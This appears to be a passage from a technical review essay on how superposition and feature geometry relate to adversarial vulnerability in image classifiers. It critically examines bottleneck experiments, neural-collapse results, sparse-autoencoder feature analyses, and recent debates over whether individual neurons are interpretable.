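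The following calculation is not in the paper. At width 2, the readout directions lie in a plane. When the classes are evenly spaced around a circle, the correlation between the two profiles over all the classes equals the cosine of the angle between the latent shift and w_t − w_s. Now suppose the shift points in a random direction, with the single condition that it has a positive component along w_t − w_s. The angle is then anywhere between −90° and 90°, and the average cosine is

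2/π ≈ 0.64

Leaving out the source and target changes this a little. With ten classes, the average ranges from 0.58 when the two classes are opposite each other to 0.69 when they are neighbours. The MLP-Mixer's 0.70 at width 2 is therefore about the average for a random shift with a positive component between neighbouring classes. The ResNet-50's 0.80 and the transformer's 0.89 are clearly higher.

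The average also falls as the width grows. The next table compares this average with the transformer's results at the smallest budget. The middle column gives the average cosine for a random shift with a positive component, without the small adjustment for the two omitted classes.

| Classes and width | Random shift | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, width 2 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 10 classes, width 3 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
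| 10 classes, width 5 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 100 classes, width 20 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 100 classes, width 30 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 100 classes, width 50 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

All six measured values are above the random ones, by a larger factor with 100 classes than with ten. The value of 0.89 at width 2 stands out most, but it is also the least surprising. Part of the rise in correlation as the bottleneck narrows would also occur with attacks that moved in roughly the right direction but otherwise ignored the class geometry.

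An attack must cross the boundary within its budget, so moving in roughly the right direction is not enough. If the available latent shift is 1.5 times the distance to the boundary, only shifts with a cosine above 0.67 succeed. At width 2, random directions that meet this condition have an average cosine of 0.89, the same as the transformer's score. If the available shift is twice the distance, the average is 0.83. At width 20, the average with twice the distance is about 0.56, slightly below the measured 0.61.

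So the strength of the evidence depends on how far past the boundary the attacks could move h. On CIFAR-10 they could probably move it well past, because a budget of 2/255 was enough to make the transformer misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly. But the paper doesn't report how far the attacks moved h compared with the distance to the boundary. An experimenter could settle this by drawing random latent shifts of the same length as the attacks' shifts, keeping those that reach the target class, and computing the correlation for them. The team that replicated the argmax experiments ran the equivalent check in that setting.

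A second possible explanation for the lower correlations at larger budgets is that attacks don't need to be as efficient. A longer perturbation can succeed while pointing less directly at the boundary.

The average input profile of attacks on other images between the same two classes would be a stronger baseline than random shifts. It would include whatever distortion the lower layers usually cause, so it might predict a new attack better than r does. But r has the advantage of not requiring gradients. The formula had no such advantage in the argmax task, where it was the same vector as the margin gradient. Like the formula, both r and the average profile still require knowing the target class.

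### When the classes have room

At width 10, the average overlap between CIFAR-10 classes was 0.12. When ten directions are equally separated and as far apart as possible, each pair has a cosine of −1/9, an overlap of about 0.11 in size. This arrangement is called a simplex, and its three-class version is three directions 120° apart.

In a simplex, the entry of r for every bystander class is zero, because it equals the class's overlap with the target minus its overlap with the source, and both are −1/9. In the trained networks, only small departures from the simplex can correlate with the attack. The correlation of 0.16 at width 10 therefore doesn't show that the attack moved h in an unexpected direction. The attack could have moved h exactly along w_t − w_s with almost no sign of it in the bystander classes.

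Other evidence suggests that attacks on such networks do move h roughly that way. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on ResNet18 and VGG networks trained to neural collapse, the state in which the activation vectors of each class gather around one corner of a simplex. The attacks moved the activation vectors from one corner to near another, usually at only a small angle to the wrong class's average, although the vectors' lengths varied. Random noise with the same variance as the attacks barely disturbed the arrangement.

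An untargeted attack only has to make some other class score higher than the correct one, so the activation vector could have ended up somewhere between the other classes. The result supports the idea that the difference between two class directions predicts the latent shift. But in a simplex the same angle separates every pair of class directions, so the geometry can't predict which wrong class the attack will produce.

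Su and colleagues also provide strong evidence that the geometry of the last layer does not determine how vulnerable a deep network is. They trained the same kinds of network adversarially until the networks classified every attacked training image correctly, and the classes again formed a simplex. The ordinary networks had the same angles between their classes, but attacks reduced their accuracy on those images to 0%. In a third set of networks, trained with a different robust method called TRADES, the classes did not form a simplex. The comparison applies to training images, because the classes are arranged much less regularly on new ones.

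The difference between these networks has to come from the layers below. Su and colleagues classified attacked images by the nearest class average at an early layer of the ordinary networks, and were right about 40% of the time. The later layers had amplified the attack's effect on the final answer.

The class geometry for CIFAR-100 is less regular than a simplex. At width 100, the transformer has as many dimensions as classes, so the classes don't have to overlap, but the correlation was still 0.34. Similar classes may keep overlapping readout directions even when there is room to separate them. If so, r captures which classes the network represents similarly, which can be useful even when there are enough dimensions for every class.

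### Overlap without an engineered bottleneck

An inserted bottleneck may create a structure that ordinary networks lack, so Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without one and varied the strength of weight decay. Stronger weight decay made the representations occupy fewer dimensions. As the effective dimension fell from 29 to 6, the correlation between the two profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

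Six dimensions are fewer than the nine that a simplex of ten classes needs. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) offer a reason why networks might use so few. They showed in a simplified model that penalising the weights of several layers favours solutions with fewer dimensions than a simplex, and they found the same low-rank structure in networks trained on real data. Ordinary training can therefore make classes overlap, even without a narrow layer.

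In six dimensions, a random shift with a positive component would have an average cosine of about 0.34, so the score of 0.79 is a better result than the transformer's 0.89 at width 2. The same question about spare length applies to it. Weight decay also affects much besides the number of dimensions. It shrinks the margins, and it may make the lower layers respond more evenly in different directions, which would bring JJᵀ closer to a multiple of the identity and raise the correlation by itself. Measuring JJᵀ in each network could test this.

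These runs show that the attack's effect on the class scores becomes more predictable as the number of dimensions falls. Stevinson and colleagues don't report these networks' accuracy under attack, so it's unclear whether the networks also become easier to attack. Earlier research on compressed networks doesn't answer that question. According to *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), some researchers found that compression helps robustness, while others found that the effect depends heavily on the kind and degree of compression and on the attack.

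### Equal vulnerability at every width

Narrowing a layer reduces what a network can represent, and a less capable network might be more fragile in general. To test this explanation, Stevinson and colleagues compared attacks with ordinary damage to the image. For the damage, they used CIFAR-10-C, whose test images have 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and weather effects. The attacks were ℓ∞ PGD with a budget of 2/255. The last column of the table gives the loss of accuracy under attack divided by the accuracy on clean images.

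| Width | Clean images | Corrupted images | Attacked images | Correct answers lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 85% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 85% |

Accuracy on corrupted images follows accuracy on clean ones, while accuracy under attack stays between 11.5% and 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues argue that if vulnerability were a general effect of reduced capacity, accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy under attack would fall together. They conclude that the attacks exploit a specific geometric mechanism. Shi and colleagues agree that the different trends help distinguish adversarial vulnerability from a general loss of predictive ability, but describe the evidence from deep networks as more indirect than that from the argmax task.

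The table is evidence against reduced capacity as the cause of the vulnerability, since the widest network is just as easy to attack as the others. It is also evidence against overlap in the last layer, since average overlap falls from 0.61 to 0.12 between width 2 and width 10 while accuracy under attack rises by only 2.3 points. Relative to clean accuracy, the network with the most overlap is the hardest to attack, by a small margin. In the argmax task, no attack succeeded once the network had as many dimensions as classes, but here attacks under that condition overturned 85% of the correct answers.

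This is consistent with the paper's main claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and Stevinson and colleagues say explicitly that it isn't the only cause. But it limits what we can conclude from the correlations. The class geometry matches the attack's effect on the scores well at width 2 and hardly at all at width 10, yet the attacks succeed about equally often at both widths. The overlap between classes affects which scores an attack changes but has little effect on whether the attack works.

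The perturbation budget may hide a difference in robustness between the networks. When an attack defeats more than 80% of the images at every width, one network can't do much worse than another. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation for each image, or using a much smaller budget, would show whether the narrow networks' decision boundaries are closer to the images.

An earlier version of the paper did find a difference. Stevinson and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, froze its weights, and then trained only the bottleneck and the class scores. They divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy. This ratio fell from 81.8% at width 10 to 61.7% at width 2 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, and from 54.9% to 41.7% with an ℓ2 budget of 1. Attacks also transferred better between networks with narrower bottlenecks.

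Freezing the lower layers helps test the last layer because the features that reach the bottleneck stay the same while its width changes. The effect was modest, and clean accuracy fell from 81% to 54% as the bottleneck narrowed. Images that the narrow networks still classified correctly may have been closer to a boundary only because those networks were less certain. Stevinson and colleagues ran the comparison with corrupted images only on the later networks, so it can't rule out this explanation for the networks with frozen layers.

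They also ran the attacked images through the original transformer without the bottleneck. Its logits changed in a similar pattern, so the perturbations weren't purely a product of the added layer. Its answers usually did not change, but this is limited evidence that compression made the attacks succeed, because the attack stopped as soon as the bottlenecked network gave a wrong answer. A perturbation just large enough to fool one network will often be too small to fool a more accurate one.

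In the later networks, where all the layers trained together, a wide bottleneck no longer had an advantage. The vulnerability of the network with ten dimensions must arise mostly before its last layer. Interference among features such as textures and parts of objects could still cause it in the earlier layers, but those features have no labels and no readout directions that a researcher can take from the weights.

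## Features that must first be discovered

To apply feature geometry to a layer in the middle of a network, a researcher first has to find that layer's features. In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley did this for a classifier small enough to map by hand, then used the map to design images it would misclassify.

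### A classifier whose features fit on a plot

The network classifies handwritten digits and has two branches. In the first, a hidden layer of 128 neurons feeds a final layer that computes the class scores. A penalty on total activation keeps most neurons at zero for any one image, which makes each neuron more likely to respond to one recognisable pattern. Wilkinson and Anley treat these 128 neurons as the features.

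The second branch compresses the 128 activations to two numbers, then expands them using the transpose of the same matrix, a bias and a ReLU, as the toy autoencoders do. It then passes the recovered features to the same final layer, so the branches differ only in the compression. Accuracy on test images was 95.81% without the compression and 94.34% with it.

Each feature's direction in the compressed layer is two numbers, so Wilkinson and Anley could draw all the directions on a flat plot. Nearly 40 of the 128 neurons responded to at least one image in a batch of 64 test images, and most of those responded only or mainly to one digit. One exception detects a loop in the upper part of the image and responds to both 4s and 9s. On the plot, the features for 5 lie about midway between the features for 3 and those for 0.

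In a plane, the sum of two vectors points between them. An image that activates features for both 3 and 0 should therefore produce an activation vector that points towards the features for 5. Ordinary training images rarely combine a 3 with a 0, so training does little to prevent this mistake.

### Adding a 3 and a 0

A neuron in the hidden layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights, displayed as an image, show the pattern that activates it most. Wilkinson and Anley added the pattern of one feature for 0 to the pattern of one feature for 3 and fed the sum to the network. The activation vector was (8.99, −3.41), which points along the features for 5, and the compressed branch strongly predicted a 5. The uncompressed branch ranked 3 first but gave no digit a high score.

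They also drew a 3 combined with a 0 by hand, using only black and white pixels. The drawing activated one feature for 0, two features for 3 and no others. Its activation vector was (1.38, −1.22), and the compressed branch again predicted a 5. This vector is a fifth as long as the first one and points about 21° away from it, so the attack doesn't depend on exact pixel values.

The comparison between the branches is good evidence that the compression causes the mistake, because both branches use the same features and the same final layer. But it covers only one pair of digits, and a fuller test would count how many predictions hold across all 45 pairs. The prediction is also unusually easy in two dimensions, because many pairs of digits have a third digit between them.

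Wilkinson and Anley present their method as an alternative to gradient-based attacks. The first image does not entirely avoid gradients, because the weights of a hidden-layer neuron are also the gradient of its input with respect to the pixels. The hand-drawn image does, because drawing it only requires knowing that the features for 5 lie between those for 3 and 0.

### Why the combined image is not a small perturbation

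Drawing a 0 over a 3 changes perhaps 100 pixels from black to white. This change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the largest possible, and an ℓ2 norm of 10. The digit attacks by Szegedy and colleagues changed pixels by about 0.06, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.7.

The correct answer also changes. A person sees a 3 and a 0 on top of each other, so no single digit is right. Wilkinson and Anley used their map to predict which wrong answer an unusual combination of features would produce, not how to change a given image slightly, and they don't claim to explain ordinary adversarial perturbations. To test the map on small perturbations, a researcher could start from ordinary 3s, predict from the plot which wrong digit is easiest to reach, and compare the prediction with PGD's result.

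Their general condition for a successful attack also needs a correction. They add up the interference from all the other features and require the total to exceed the largest feature strength:

Σ |aᵢ(vᵢ · vₜ)| / ‖vₜ‖ > max(a)

Here t is the target feature, which the sum leaves out. The absolute values make opposing effects add up instead of cancelling, so the sum has to keep the signs. With absolute values, two features of strength 1 with overlaps of 0.6 and −0.6 would give a total of 1.2, although together they leave the target's readout unchanged.

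### Estimating directions with a sparse autoencoder

Larger networks have too many features to map by hand, and their neurons may not correspond to features at all. An SAE estimates the directions by turning an activation vector h into a longer list of feature strengths z and then rebuilding h from them:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

h′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training minimises ‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ zᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps the strengths small and mostly zero. The vectors dᵢ form the dictionary, and their inner products estimate the Gram matrix.

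The estimates depend on how the researcher sets up the SAE, including the weight λ of its sparsity penalty. Suppose a single feature has strength a, and a dictionary direction of length 1 matches it exactly. The best activation z minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2 or zero, whichever is larger. With λ = 0.1, the SAE omits any feature weaker than 0.05.

An oversized dictionary can also split one feature into several similar ones. Bereska and colleagues tested this on a small network whose task has a limited number of meaningful features, using dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the layer. As the dictionary grew, the estimated number of features levelled off when λ was 0.1 or somewhat higher, but kept growing when λ was 0.01.

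### Overlaps in a language model's dictionary

Wilkinson and Anley measured the overlaps in one dictionary from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. For each of the dictionary's roughly 65,000 directions, they ranked its cosines with all the others. The largest cosine averaged 0.49 and the 27th largest averaged 0.25. Four features that each have an overlap of 0.25 with a fifth can therefore together change its readout as much as the fifth feature does at the same strength.

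An attacker who could set the feature strengths directly would need to change each one only slightly. If a feature's 27 nearest neighbours all overlap with it by at least 0.25, spreading a change of length 1 equally over them raises the feature's readout by at least √27 × 0.25, or about 1.3, compared with 1 for putting the whole change into the feature itself.

However, large overlaps aren't necessarily harmful. If 65,000 directions pointed at random in a space of a few thousand dimensions, the largest cosine for each would typically be less than 0.1. The measured average of 0.49 is much higher, so crowding alone probably doesn't explain the overlaps. Many of the closest pairs probably have related meanings or come from one feature that the SAE has split. It isn't a mistake for a kitten feature to slightly raise the readout for cats. Wilkinson and Anley say they can't tell how much of the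 overlap comes from related meanings.

Their experiments with toy autoencoders support this reading. In one, they placed three features in two dimensions and varied how often two of them occurred together. Those two pointed in opposite directions when they were independent but lay side by side when they were correlated.

Another experiment used only independent features, so related meanings could not explain the overlaps. As the number of dimensions grew, the average worst overlap fell to a cosine of about 0.14. It then rose to about 0.21 between 256 and 512 dimensions, and Wilkinson and Anley have no convincing explanation for the rise. These overlaps are much smaller than those in the Gemma dictionary, but they are between unrelated features, which are what matter for an attack.

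### More active features in attacked images

Gorton and Lewis used SAEs to see how attacks change the features in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. They expected an attack that exploits interference to activate many features, since each one can help disturb others in the next layer. The table gives the average number of active features for clean images, images attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and images attacked with PGD. Each average covers 100,000 images.

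| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last stage, PGD images activate 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while FGSM images activate about as many as clean images. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to PGD's greater strength, because its repeated steps can exploit interference that has accumulated through the layers. But one-step attacks like FGSM often fool ordinary networks too. If these FGSM images fooled the network, an attack can succeed without activating many extra features in the last stage.

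The rise in active features under PGD also has possible explanations other than interference. PGD can keep increasing the loss after the network's answer has changed, which may push the activation vector far from the SAE's training data. It may then take many SAE features to describe the vector. A longer vector also pushes more features above the SAE's activation threshold. An experimenter could test these explanations by moving the activation vectors of clean images the same distance as PGD does, but in random directions, and counting the active features again.

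The last stage of a standard ResNet18 has 512 dimensions, but Gorton and Lewis list 2,048, the width of the larger ResNet-50. If the true figure is 512, a description that uses 351 features is hardly sparse, and the SAE's main assumption fails for PGD images.

Gorton and Lewis also compared ordinary networks with networks trained against ℓ2 attacks of increasing size. With a fixed number of active features (8, 16 or 32), SAEs reconstructed a network's activations more accurately the more robust the network was. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer that holds more features is harder to describe with a few of them. They say they can't think of another change to the network that would reduce the reconstruction error.

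The activations of robust networks may vary along fewer directions, as they did in Stevinson and colleagues' transformers under strong weight decay. An SAE with eight active features can fairly easily describe activations that occupy six dimensions, however much the features overlap. But fewer dimensions also leave less room to keep the classes apart, so easier reconstruction can go together with more overlap.

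### An attack that survives reconstruction

An SAE never reconstructs an activation vector perfectly. If an attack worked mainly through the part the SAE leaves out, the SAE's features would do little to explain it. Stevinson and colleagues checked whether this happens in the image network of a CLIP model, using public SAEs with 49,152 features for activation vectors of 768 numbers.

They collected 10,000 images that the model classified correctly, then attacked each one with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 to make a copy that the model misclassified. Next, they replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the later layers as usual. The table gives the model's accuracy.

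| Layer replaced | Original images | Images with random noise | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| 8 | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| 11 | 86% | 85% | 11% |

Most attacks still work after the SAE reconstructs the activation, so the features it keeps carry enough of the attack to cause the mistake. At layer 11, the reconstruction corrects the prediction for 11% of the attacked images but also makes it wrong for 14% of the originals. This may be because the SAE is less accurate at that layer and disturbs both kinds of image, rather than because it separates the attack from the rest of the activation.

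Stevinson and colleagues then compared which features were active in original, attacked and noisy images. The noisy images are a useful control because they show which changes any disturbance would cause. The researchers describe this work as preliminary and leave the discovery of features in intermediate layers to future research.

### Why these results do not predict the direction

In both studies, the researchers computed the attack from gradients and then examined its effect on the features. They did not use the dictionary to predict which way the pixels would change. The number of active features also does not indicate an attack's direction, since two perpendicular attacks could each activate 351 features.

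To make a prediction, a researcher would have to use the dictionary before running the attack. In the last layer of a classifier, the inner product

qᵢ = dᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ)

estimates whether an attack from class s to class t will strengthen or weaken feature i. This is the latent profile from the experiments on image classifiers, with discovered features in place of the known class directions. The researcher could write down the values of q and then compare them with the changes that PGD causes in new images.

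As with the known class directions, the right baseline would be random shifts that also reach the target class. In earlier layers, the nonlinear layers above determine which changes favour the target, so the researcher would have to replace wₜ − wₛ with the gradient of the margin at that layer. The prediction would then no longer be independent of gradients.

The Kempner Institute's *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses feature geometry to predict which combinations of concepts a model is likely to fail on, without running the model on specific inputs that contain them. The method looks for meaningful situations that cause errors, not for the direction of a small change to a given input.

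### More features in robust networks

Gorton and Lewis's reconstruction results suggest that adversarial training reduces superposition in ResNet-18. This conflicts with the growth in features that Bereska and colleagues found in the deeper layers of a ResNet-18.

Their measure of superposition is the effective number of features per neuron. The effective number is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation in the SAE. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, but shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give only 2.6. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 features were active at least sometimes, and F was 5,600.

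The measure works well in toy models, where superposition can be computed directly from the weights. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and the superposition estimated through an SAE had a correlation of 0.94 with the computed value.

In the image classifiers, whether adversarial training raised or lowered the number of features depended on how much room the network had for its task:

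- Single-layer networks with 8 hidden neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes.
- Pictures of clothing led to larger losses than handwritten digits did, with the same numbers of classes.
- In the ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features. When the network was a quarter as wide, the growth in the deepest layers disappeared.

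Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network adds features that help defend it if it has spare capacity, and drops its less useful features if it doesn't. This doesn't explain every result, since on tasks with three classes, mild adversarial training increased the number of features but stronger training reduced it below the starting point.

The attack budgets in training were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If they limit the change to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, they are reasonable for handwritten digits but very large for photographs. The smallest would be about 25/255, compared with the 8/255 commonly used on CIFAR-10. The growth in the ResNet-18 might then occur only with unusually severe training.

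The two sets of results may also conflict less than they appear to, because they come from different measures of superposition. Suppose a layer uses 1,000 features equally often but only one at a time. F is then 1,000, yet an SAE with eight active features can reconstruct the layer almost perfectly. This layer may have a lot of superposition by Bereska and colleagues' measure but has little by Gorton and Lewis's.

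The scale of the activations can also affect how many features an SAE finds. With λ = 0.1, an SAE omits a feature of strength 0.04 but includes it if adversarial training doubles all the activations. The number of features would then rise even though the network represents the same things. Gorton and Lewis reduced this problem by standardising each network's activations before training their SAEs.

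A more direct test would use the angles in the SAE dictionaries to measure how much features that are active together overlap, then compare ordinary networks with robust ones. Bereska and colleagues propose training a single SAE on both kinds of network, which would show whether adversarial training adds new features or replaces vulnerable ones.

### If single neurons are mostly interpretable

In late 2026, several researchers argued that a second network is often unnecessary, because single neurons are much easier to understand than the field had believed. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition in image networks. One example was a circuit that Cammarata and a colleague found in 2019, in which the network seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover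 it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early evidence, with changes to its architecture but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job when Cammarata counted positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored.

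Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but contributes the word "John" in both cases.

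Interpretable neurons would make feature directions easier to obtain. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each of these neurons adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running total that carries information between a transformer's layers. A researcher can take this vector directly from the weights.

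The weights also contain the directions along which later neurons read the residual stream. The inner product of one neuron's output vector with a later neuron's input weights estimates how strongly the first affects the second. This estimate covers only the direct path and leaves out the attention and normalisation steps in between.

Interpretable neurons can still interfere with one another. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of these neurons but writes to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. Suppose the vectors all have length 1 and are spread as evenly as possible. Then changing the other neurons' activations by a vector of length 1 can raise the readout along one neuron's output vector by √(14,336/4,096 − 1), or about 1.6. Changing that neuron's own activation by 1 raises the readout by 1.

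Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. If Linsefors is right, an interference-based account of attacks should concentrate on the residual stream.

The amount of interference also depends on how many neurons are active at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay) kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in one model, and its loss rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of one) fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold.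 Interference in larger models is therefore a sum of more terms, although these models also have more dimensions to spread them over.

Comparing the two versions of InceptionV1 could test whether mixing unrelated concepts in single neurons makes a network vulnerable. If it does, the version with interpretable neurons should be harder to attack at the same accuracy. If both are equally vulnerable, either the harmful interference persists in networks with interpretable neurons or something else causes most of the vulnerability.

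Even if we know what each direction means, we might not be able to predict what a combination will do. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained pairs of steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour when added to its activations. Each vector steered the model towards its own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one.

In the digit classifier, overlap between fixed directions was enough to turn a 3 and a 0 into a 5. Hewitt attributes the language-model result to strongly nonlinear processing, which a table of overlaps would not capture. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often such combinations arise without that training. Small perturbations may avoid the problem if the network is nearly linear over that distance, but a researcher would have to measure its response to find out.
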